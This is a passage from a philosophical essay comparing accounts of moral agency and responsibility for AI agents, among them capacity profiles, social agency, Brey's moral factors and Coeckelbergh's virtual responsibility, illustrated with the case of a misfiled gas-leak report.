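Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, also use profiles, which cover seven capacities: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this without outside control. Even a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has a modest profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand shows none of these capacities, even if the current carries it along the same path as the larva.

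Chai and Railton find the main contrasts between humans and current AI agents further up the scale. People form and revise their ultimate goals, whereas AI agents mostly work out the steps towards goals that people give them. Humans evolved under pressures that favoured concern for others. AI agents have no such inheritance, though they are trained on text that humans wrote. They also think that chatbots only simulate traits such as supportiveness. However, researchers can examine the inside of a network in ways that they can't examine another person, so machines aren't more mysterious than people in every respect.

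Chai and Railton argue that none of this prevents us from holding AI agents to account, because the law already holds companies to account without supposing that a company has a single mind or feels guilty. They say it is enough that such agents can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or break norms, and respond to benefits and harms.

Unlike the profile alone, this list sets a threshold for accountability, but the threshold seems too low. Theo can pursue a goal, cooperate, break a rule and respond to the promise of a biscuit, yet nobody would fine him for the fire. If meeting the list is enough to hold the company and the program accountable, it should be enough for him too. Chai and Railton could answer that they are discussing regulation, which has different aims from blame, and that parents do regulate four-year-olds. The list would then show when it makes sense to apply norms to an agent,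 but not when the agent deserves blame for breaking them.

They also argue that AI agents would have their own reasons to accept norms. Almost any goal is easier to reach with security, resources and freedom from interference, so an AI agent would have as much reason as a person to prevent one powerful agent from dominating the rest. The argument is attractive because it applies to humans and machines on the same terms, but it is much weaker for an agent strong enough to dominate the others and for a program with no goals beyond the phone call.

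Symons and Abumusab use degrees of agency for a different purpose, to work out which people are responsible. They object to "threshold" accounts, which treat something as either an agent or not, usually by comparing it with an adult human. For example, when a driver brakes in a car with anti-lock brakes, a control unit releases and reapplies the brakes faster than anyone can think. The driver chose to brake, but it would be unfair to blame her for the unit's adjustments. To see this, we have to be able to say that the unit decided something, even though nobody would blame the unit either.

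Agency also varies with the setting. A self-driving car may drive well on a motorway but badly in a narrow street where an ambulance needs to pass. Drivers in Lisbon might partly mount the pavement to make room, which would alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. Symons and Abumusab use "social agency" to mean the ability to act in a social world and respond to its norms. A car that didn't know the local custom would have little social agency in either city. Chatbots have some, because they can steer a conversation and follow rules about what to say.

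In Joan's case, the program had enough social agency to get her address and calm her down. If it also decided by itself that the report was routine, Nora has a good excuse, and we should ask who let it make such decisions. If it only put the message in a queue for Nora to sort, she doesn't have that excuse. Degrees of social agency help us divide responsibility among people and let us treat like cases alike, as long as the settings are alike. They don't show where responsibility begins. Symons and Abumusab take no position on whether moral agency needs a threshold, and they accept that an agent either is or isn't morally responsible for what it does.

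### Moral factors

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, thinks it is a mistake to stretch the word "agent" this far. He proposes two complementary kinds of ethics. Individual ethics studies people, their deliberations and their actions. Structural ethics studies networks of people and things, including the moral factors in them. Some of these factors help produce an outcome directly, and others influence how people behave.

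Moral factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump and a traffic controller are both intentional positive factors in safe driving, while a pothole that makes drivers slow down is an accidental one. In Joan's case, a gas alarm would have been an intentional positive factor. The program was a negative factor, and an accidental one if nobody meant it to delay urgent reports. Unlike the alarm, a sticker on the phone saying "Report gas leaks at once" would have worked by influencing what Nora did.

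With this vocabulary, an investigator can list everything that contributed to the fire without first arguing about which items are agents. She can then recommend changes to any of them, such as a new rule for the program or a weekend rota. Responsibility is a separate matter, and Brey answers the first question definitely by assigning it only to human beings when artefacts are involved.

Brey's grounds for that answer are less definite. He defines a moral agent as a being that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that is responsible for its actions. The third feature can't help us decide who is responsible, because we would need to know that already to apply it. He adds that artificial agents have no free will and can't feel pleasure or pain. A program that could deliberate about morality but lacked free will and these feelings would be only a "quasi-moral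 agent". Neither condition is specific to humans, so Brey can treat like cases alike if he would apply them to a machine that met both. His individual ethics, however, covers only people, and an organisation belongs to the structural side even if its decisions differ from what most of its members wanted.

### Judging agents by how they appear

Brey's conditions are hard to apply because nobody can directly observe free will or pain in another being. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, concludes that we should stop applying such conditions and start from how agents appear to us. He argues that courts and families already do this. A jury can't inspect a defendant's mind, so it reconstructs the events and judges how the defendant comes across.

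Coeckelbergh calls the agency and responsibility that we ascribe in this way "virtual". If a robot appears to choose freely and to understand what morality requires, we are justified in holding it virtually responsible, whatever goes on inside it. We should then blame it only virtually, and it would be enough for the robot to appear unhappy about the blame. He is not keen on punishing robots, though, and worries that doing so would make society less humane.

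He thought such a robot unlikely in the near future. Until someone builds one, he said, we should blame users and designers when things go wrong, unless they can show that they weren't responsible. This default is sensible, and it would help Joan because she can't investigate the program herself.

But the default ends when a machine looks enough like a moral agent, and its maker controls how it looks. Suppose the company runs two copies of the same program. One replies to Joan's complaint with "Error in category 4", and the other apologizes in a warm voice and says it should have known better. Both misfiled the report for the same reason, but only the second appears to be a moral agent. Symons and Abumusab point out that developers make chatbots seem human by having them say "I" and refer to histories and bodies they don't have. They deny that a thing's agency can depend on how people perceive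 it.

Coeckelbergh says that some perceptions are more adequate than others, so he could tell Joan to look more closely. She might then discover that the two copies run on the same code. But he would need a standard other than appearance to call that discovery more adequate than her first impression. Without one, he would have to treat things the same whenever they seem the same, and a good voice actor could change his verdict.

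### Whether added properties only restate a preference for humans

A defender of full neutrality may suspect that all these refinements are excuses for putting humans in their own subclass. On this view, people start out convinced that Nora is special, look for something she has and the program lacks, and add it to the model. If a machine acquires that property, they look for another.

Brey's paper gives some support to this suspicion. He wants to keep the traditional concept of agency partly because it has a role in "our moral image of a human being", and he thinks calling screwdrivers agents would damage this image. Someone who doesn't already think humans need a special image has no reason to accept this.

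His other, better reason is that explaining an action by the agent's reasons tells us something that a list of causes leaves out, and lets us respond differently. We can only redesign or remove a speed bump, but we can argue with Nora, much as Samir could have reasoned with a teenager who ran over his tortoise. This explains why the ability to deliberate matters, and the explanation doesn't depend on Nora's being human. People still dispute whether a program deliberates when someone gives it a reason or merely changes its output, but that dispute is about the program, not the value of deliberation.

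The neutralist could accept all this and propose keeping "agent" as a broad class, with deliberation and responsibility attached whenever the agent is human. Brey rejects this proposal because he thinks that if these features are no longer part of the concept, people will not think of them when they use it, and the features will become less central to their thinking. He offers no evidence for this psychological prediction. It may be right about newspaper readers who see the word "agent" without explanation, but it is less plausible for a modeller who has the subclasses written out in front of her.

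We can check a property for bias by asking what the critic would say if a machine had it and a human didn't. Being able to examine one's reasons passes this test because it excludes Theo, who is human. Having human parents clearly fails. Free will is harder to judge. If a critic can't describe any evidence that would show a machine had it, they are using the term much like a label for humans, even if their definition never mentions humans.

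The charge of favouring humans also fits blame rather badly. Someone who prefers her own kind would usually want to protect them, but under the added properties Nora is to blame for the fire and the program is not. The preference could do more harm when giving praise. If the program had saved Joan's life by calling an engineer in time, and the company credited Nora because she was the only human on duty, Nora would be getting credit for something she hadn't done.
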